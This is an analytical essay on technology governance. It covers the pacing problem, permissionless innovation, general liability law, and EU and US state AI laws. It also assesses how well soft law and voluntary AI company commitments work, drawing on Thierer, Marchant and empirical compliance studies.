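Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, argues that determinism and permissionless innovation both block democratic control of technology. A governing mentality is a set of unexamined assumptions that shapes what people think politics can do. Determinists assume that people should adapt to whatever engineers make possible. Citizens who accept this stop trying to steer technology, which makes the belief look true. Dotson's example is American farming in the mid-20th century, when promoters of "agribusiness" presented large-scale industrial agriculture as inevitable. This helped them win government support and discouraged debate about its drawbacks.

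Dotson regards permissionless innovation as related to determinism but more sophisticated. Its supporters admit that nobody can predict a technology's effects, but they assume that the surprises will be mostly good and that people will adapt. Dotson objects that taxi drivers who lose their livelihoods to an app, or workers who sort toxic electronic waste, might not describe themselves as creatively adapting. Many of the rules that innovators want to escape protect people. Hotel taxes, for example, pay for safety inspections. He calls permissionless innovation "innovation without representation" because political action is the main way for people outside the market to influence it.

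Other scholars have made a similar complaint about the pacing problem itself. Crootof and Ard quote Meg Leta Jones, who wrote in 2018 that scholars and policymakers who accept the pacing problem "unnecessarily accept a degree of irrelevance". They also quote the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976 called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

Dotson doesn't measure how far these beliefs affect legislation, and one of his own examples weakens his case. In 2015 Tom Wheeler, then head of the Federal Communications Commission, promised to protect innovators' right to launch products "without asking anyone's permission" while proposing new regulations on internet providers. Thierer also rejects inevitability and accepts exceptions to permissionless innovation. Dotson's better objection is that the people at risk must argue for an exception, often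 before they have any evidence.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is the strongest recent defence of Thierer's side. He accepts that legislatures and agencies struggle to keep pace with technology, but argues that they shouldn't try, because the general law of negligence, fraud, contract and property is already adequate.

Defamation by chatbot is his best example. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law can cover this seemingly new kind of wrong because it has never required a human author. It requires someone to publish a false and damaging statement through some fault of their own. In 1983 a Georgia court applied defamation law to a phone company that had printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". By the same reasoning, a developer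 who learns of a chatbot's false statement and keeps publishing it can be liable.

Crashes in which nobody can find the fault are harder cases. Dickinson suggests that courts could hold manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, or presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without it. A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go forward even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software bug.

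Thierer thinks special statutes usually do worse, because legislators can't gather the scattered knowledge they would need and tend to rely on the biggest companies for advice. He also warns that such laws age badly. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to stop hackers, then extended it in 1996 to almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors could then argue that an employee who broke an office computer policy had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021.

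That history also shows how slow courts can be, since the judges took 25 years to settle the question. General law has also been less constant than Dickinson suggests. Crootof and Ard describe how American courts, faced with many injuries from industrial machinery, began to require victims to prove carelessness, possibly to protect young industries. Most importantly, a court usually acts after somebody has been hurt, which is tolerable for libel and most car crashes but a poor way to deal with a catastrophe.

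Dickinson may not support Thierer on informal guidance, which is one of the forms of soft law that Thierer prefers. Dickinson complains that agencies discouraged by slow rulemaking turn to such guidance, which makes them less accountable to the public.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, disputes that lighter regulation explains American success in technology. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she attributes Europe's weaker industry mainly to its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. However, a 2022 study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, which Dickinson cites, found that Europe's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Both claims can be true, because a rule can reduce the number of apps without being the reason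 Europe has no company like Google. Bradford also accepts that badly timed rules can lock in early designs, so she and Dickinson disagree mainly about how often this happens.

### The record on AI

The European Union's AI Act is the best evidence for a lag. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the draft sorted AI systems by their use, with strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during negotiations over the bill, and legislators had to add duties for such models before reaching a deal in December 2023.

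The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reported that an amending law had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

American states moved faster. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits and is the first state law to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

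| Law | Adopted | Duties start | Time after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 5 years or more |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits from 2028) | 4 years 1 month |

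The EU's rules for the newest technology took effect first, and the oldest part of the Act is the one that has been delayed. The Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. This failure of implementation would have been a problem even if AI had not advanced. The amendment took only about eight months to go from proposal to law.

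The state laws show that legislatures can respond to a new technology within a few years, although models improved enormously in that time. To reduce the risk of obsolescence, the laws require developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, which can change as the models do. California also told a state agency to review its law's key definitions every year. Dickinson's general law can't easily produce such safety plans, since nobody can sue a company for failing to publish one unless some law requires it. But it's too early to say whether the state laws prevent harm.

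### Too much law, too soon

In 2024 Thierer proposed that Congress declare a "learning period", a moratorium on new AI regulation that would also bind the states. Congress had imposed similar pauses on internet access taxes in 1998 and on passenger safety rules for private spaceflight in 2004. In May 2025 Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier called for Congress to preempt state AI laws, in an article that Dickinson cites. They counted 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of that year, though most bills never become law.

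That same month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium left generally applicable laws in place, much as Dickinson would want. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. If politicians had embraced permissionless innovation as Dotson feared, the vote would have been closer.

Thierer was still worried after the November 2026 midterms. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), he predicted that the new Democratic Congress would not pass a comprehensive AI law and that states would add to a "growing patchwork". He expected more state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, new mandates for robotics, and tougher limits on data centres.

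Thierer now complains that too much law is arriving quickly, whereas the pacing problem is that too little arrives, and late. His writings suggest two reasons for holding both views. First, the views concern different legislatures. His 2018 evidence came mostly from the federal government, and he now expects deadlock in Congress to leave regulation to the states. Second, a government can pass rules quickly but be slow to fix them. The "demosclerosis" he described in 2018 was a failure of this kind, and he now warns of "compounding mandates" that will burden small companies and threaten open-source AI.

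The two views are therefore consistent, but together they amount to a different claim from the one in 2018. If states can regulate AI fast enough to alarm AI's defenders, legislatures aren't bound to fall behind technology. They are weak at correcting mistakes, so they lack corrigibility in Collingridge's sense. Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews, which Marchant recommended in 2011, would address that weakness more directly than a moratorium.

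The worry about small companies also applies to some state laws more than others. New York's main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though laws on chatbots or pricing could reach much smaller firms. Complying with dozens of different rules could burden those firms, and a single federal standard would help. A moratorium without such a standard would leave them with little AI-specific law beyond voluntary federal schemes. It would also remove a good source of evidence during the learning period, since nobody could compare a state that enforces audits with one that doesn't.

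## Soft law as the remedy, and its record on AI

Voluntary schemes are Thierer's main answer to the pacing problem. In *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, Hagemann, Skees and Thierer (2018) argued that informal governance had already become dominant for new technology in the United States. Their main cases were driverless cars, commercial drones, internet-connected devices and medical technology. They expected informal governance to keep replacing hard law, "for better or worse", and suggested some ways to limit its dangers.

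### How people make and revise a soft rule

In American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*, Hagemann uses the term "soft criteria" for the documents that a soft-law system produces, such as guidance, advisory circulars, opinion letters and voluntary standards. Agencies, trade associations, universities and think tanks can all write them. They get their authority from a "multistakeholder" process, which an agency usually convenes. Companies, campaigners, academics and officials discuss a proposal, look for a rough consensus, and then adopt or drop it.

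The same people can later meet again and publish a new version. A binding federal rule takes longer to change because it typically requires hearings, a public comment period and a cost-benefit analysis (Thierer 2020, *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors*). Thierer adds that participants often try to build safeguards into a product before its launch, under names such as "privacy by design". This is a form of upstream governance, so his disagreement with its advocates is mostly about whether it should be compulsory.

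Hagemann also cites three benefits that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite claimed in 1992 for giving public interest groups a role in regulation. The groups see the regulator's information, join the negotiations, and can sue under the regulatory statute just as the regulator can. A voluntary code offers only the first two, because the groups have no statute to sue under if a company ignores the code.

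### Driverless cars

The Department of Transportation published its first policy on driverless cars in September 2016. The department stressed that the guidance was not mandatory, but warned that it might make parts binding later. It also asked manufacturers to report voluntarily on how they had followed the guidance, and said it might make those reports compulsory. In Technology Liberation Front's *DOT’s Driverless Cars Guidance* (2016), Thierer asked whether this was guidance or regulation. He feared that the process would move towards requiring official approval before a car could be sold.

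The department instead issued a second version of its guidance in September 2017 and a third in October 2018, numbered like software releases. Thierer wrote in his 2022 report for the American Enterprise Institute that the new guidance mostly used the phrase "should consider", where older rules had used "shall" and "must". Officials drew on workshops with researchers, state and local governments, industry specialists and advocates. In the third version, the department announced that it would no longer assume a vehicle's driver was human. Meanwhile, Congress debated national rules for driverless cars over several sessions but passed none.

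Two revisions in just over two years is much faster than Congress usually amends a statute, but guidance can't repeal a binding rule. In the Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World*, published that October, Thierer and his two co-authors reported that Audi was keeping a self-driving feature of its new A8 out of the American market because of regulatory uncertainty. Part of the remedy was to update federal safety standards written for human drivers, which are hard law. By Thierer's own definition, removing a rule is also hard law, so an agency whose old rules block a new product still has to go through the slow process.

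The co-authors also disagree about what the guidance achieved. Hagemann says it helped avoid a patchwork of state and federal rules. In the Mercatus article, all three wrote that a patchwork of uncertainty was discouraging some companies. In 2022, Thierer was still asking how the informal federal approach would affect the patchwork of state policies.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the department's road safety agency, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Voluntary guidance had let companies proceed with testing, but the agency used its legal powers to get reliable information about crashes.

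### Why companies comply

In 2016 Thierer argued that many companies would follow an agency's "best practices", even misguided ones, because government "still wields a mighty big hammer". In 2022 he described hard law as "always waiting in the wings". A carmaker that ignores safety guidance may face a recall, a product liability suit or a claim that it deceived its customers.

Private bodies can also apply pressure. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that insurers could refuse liability cover to companies without a risk management programme, as some did with nanotechnology. Funders could attach similar conditions to grants. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he cites stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who follow agreed standards. He adds that once principles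 are well established in an industry, courts may hold a company liable for harm caused by ignoring them.

Fear of legislation can also lead an industry to regulate itself. *Soft law 2.0*, an article from the Arizona State University project that Marchant helped to lead, gives the example of video game publishers, who created their own age ratings to keep the government out.

These pressures are weaker for AI. A chatbot company, unlike a stem cell scientist, doesn't need to publish in journals. Marchant notes that guidelines work better when every company gains from following them, for instance because it makes their products compatible. AI companies may instead have to give up something profitable, such as ways to manipulate their users. Gaps in agencies' authority also weaken the pressure on these companies. Federal regulators can order a recall of defective cars, but no agency has a comparable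 general power over chatbots.

Where soft law depends on a credible threat of hard law, it will work worst when legislatures are unlikely to act, which is also when Thierer says it is necessary. In 2022 he predicted that federal AI bills would end in "lots of talk and little action". A company that believed him had little reason to behave well to head off a federal statute. State legislatures have since created some of that threat, but the federal preemption Thierer favours would remove it.

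### Permissionless innovation as the default for AI

Thierer wants soft law to supplement a default of permissionless innovation. He argues that licensing a technology in advance blocks the experiments that would have shown people better ways of doing things. For AI, this default means relying on courts, consumer protection law and voluntary standards when something goes wrong.

Thierer still allows exceptions for catastrophic or irreversible harm. In the 2022 report, he wanted Congress to have more resources and expertise so it could tell which technologies need immediate attention.

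The argument is persuasive for most individual products. If an AI tutor explains fractions badly, its maker can fix it within days, and a licensing agency would probably not have caught the fault. The argument is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the model behind the tutor may also be able to find security flaws in a bank's software. Somebody has to test the model before anyone can say whether it belongs under the default or the exception. Under Thierer's approach that testing is mostly voluntary, so a great deal depends on whether companies do it and whether anyone else sees the results.

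### The charge that soft law is too lax

In the Bridge essay, which he reposted on the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer anticipated that critics might call soft law too lax, and so open to private abuse, or too informal, and so open to government abuse. He replied briefly that the pacing problem makes both arguments "increasingly irrelevant".

In 2020 he spelled out the reasonable idea behind this reply, that people should compare soft law with the realistic alternative, which is often no governance at all. But this only shows that a weak code can be better than nothing. If statutes always arrive late, a voluntary code may be the public's main protection for years, so its faults matter more. Thierer himself soon conceded part of the critics' case. Two months after the Bridge essay, he and his co-authors wrote that both sides "have a point", and in 2022 he accepted that critics who call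 for hard law are correct "in many instances".

Marchant, who supports soft law, is more candid about its faults. He calls the lack of enforcement its "Achilles' heel", from which several other weaknesses follow:

- The "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" stay out.
- Companies can use a code as whitewash, so that a problem looks solved when it isn't.
- The wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance.
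- The public gets less reassurance than it would from government regulation.

He still thinks soft law is often "the only game in town", at least at first.

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez then measured how common the enforcement problem was. They found 634 AI soft-law programmes published up to the end of 2019 and summarised the results in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 90 percent dated from 2017 to 2019, and the public sector had created 36 percent. Most were statements of intent (344 recommendations or strategies and 158 lists of principles), while only 16 were certification or voluntary programmes. About 30 percent publicly mentioned an enforcement or implementation mechanism.

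That 30 percent covers some weak mechanisms, since the researchers counted staff training and internal committees as well as checks by outsiders. On the other hand, some programmes may have had mechanisms they didn't publicise. The survey describes the programmes' design and doesn't measure whether anyone obeyed them.

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each company against them, using evidence it had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled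 the rest.

The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the other results. The other five companies each met at most two of the commitment's three indicators, so the average could be no higher than 20.8 percent.

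A company may have scored low because it disclosed little, since most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta's partnerships with child safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the rest, but this may only show that some companies already followed these practices.

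The study therefore shows that, well over a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider often could not tell whether they had kept their word, but it doesn't prove that they broke it about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them.

Many other countries also have little hard law on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 101 governance instruments. Only 32 recommendations, or 8 percent of the positive provisions in the sample, came from a body with the power to enforce them. Even most of the 94 "must" requirements were outside hard law. Only six of the instruments were regulations or agency rules made under a statute, which officials normally use to put a law into practice.

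### Washington's voluntary schemes in 2026

The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary measures. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, invites developers to submit models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had granted this kind of access by the end of 2024, and the order could extend it to the whole industry. But Marchant's "bad guys" problem applies here too, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason not to take part.

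The Federation of American Scientists has criticised the order on similar grounds. Companies face no enforceable penalty for departing from the framework, so only reputation and public scrutiny can hold them to it. But scrutiny is difficult when outsiders can't see how a voluntary standard is set or whether companies follow it. The Federation also worries about public trust, citing a Pew Research Center report from February 2026 in which 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. However, people who doubt the government's competence may not find binding rules reassuring either.

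The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties, but they now have deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

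This improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, whereas "advancing privacy" could mean almost anything. Auditors might also provide the monitoring that the earlier scheme lacked. However, the companies are due to hire them a month before the standards are ready, so the auditors may start work without an agreed test. Wang and colleagues recommended commitments that the public can verify, and an audit that only the company reads would not allow that.

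A public promise can also have legal consequences. Marchant lists government action against deceptive business practices as one indirect way to enforce soft law. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one would be easier to pursue than one that had only promised to take safety seriously.

### The charge that soft law gives officials too much power

Thierer had worried about the second objection before he dismissed it, warning in the 2016 Technology Liberation Front post that regulation would become "almost hopelessly arbitrary". The legal scholar Tim Wu favours what he calls "agency threats", including warning letters, official speeches and private meetings. Jerry Brito, a former colleague of Thierer's, objected that such threats let regulators avoid predictable procedures. A company can challenge a formal rule in court, but not an informal warning.

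Thierer still thought this was probably much better than the old system of permits, and he hoped courts would restrain agencies that went too far. By October 2018 he and his co-authors were less hopeful, because judges tended to defer to agencies. The Supreme Court ended the main form of that deference in 2024. But judges can generally review only formal decisions, and an official's private warning usually doesn't count as one.

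Some free-market writers would go further than Thierer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation* cites the author's colleague Wayne Crews, who calls guidance documents "regulatory dark matter" because agencies end up treating them as law without the usual safeguards. The paper argues that officials should enforce a rule rigorously if it is truly necessary and otherwise leave the matter to trade associations and professional societies.

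That would have prevented the ambiguity of the 2016 driverless-car policy. But it would have forced the department to write binding rules before it knew much about the cars, or say nothing. Guidance is easier to correct, which is an advantage when regulators know little. A less drastic remedy would let agencies publish guidance but forbid them to punish a company merely for ignoring it.

The takedown of an Anthropic model in June 2026 raised the problem of official discretion in AI. Thierer and the policy analyst Neil Chilson objected to the government's unexplained use of export controls. Export controls are hard law, but using them without explanation has the same fault Brito found in agency threats. A company that doesn't know why it was restricted can't easily fix the problem or contest the decision.

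Such powers also affect voluntary schemes, because a developer may submit its next model for review out of fear of what officials could do if it refuses. That would make the scheme stricter, but only by giving officials more of the unchecked influence that Thierer warned about in 2016. Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring officials to publish their criteria, give reasons for any restriction and allow an appeal, though those requirements would have to be hard law.
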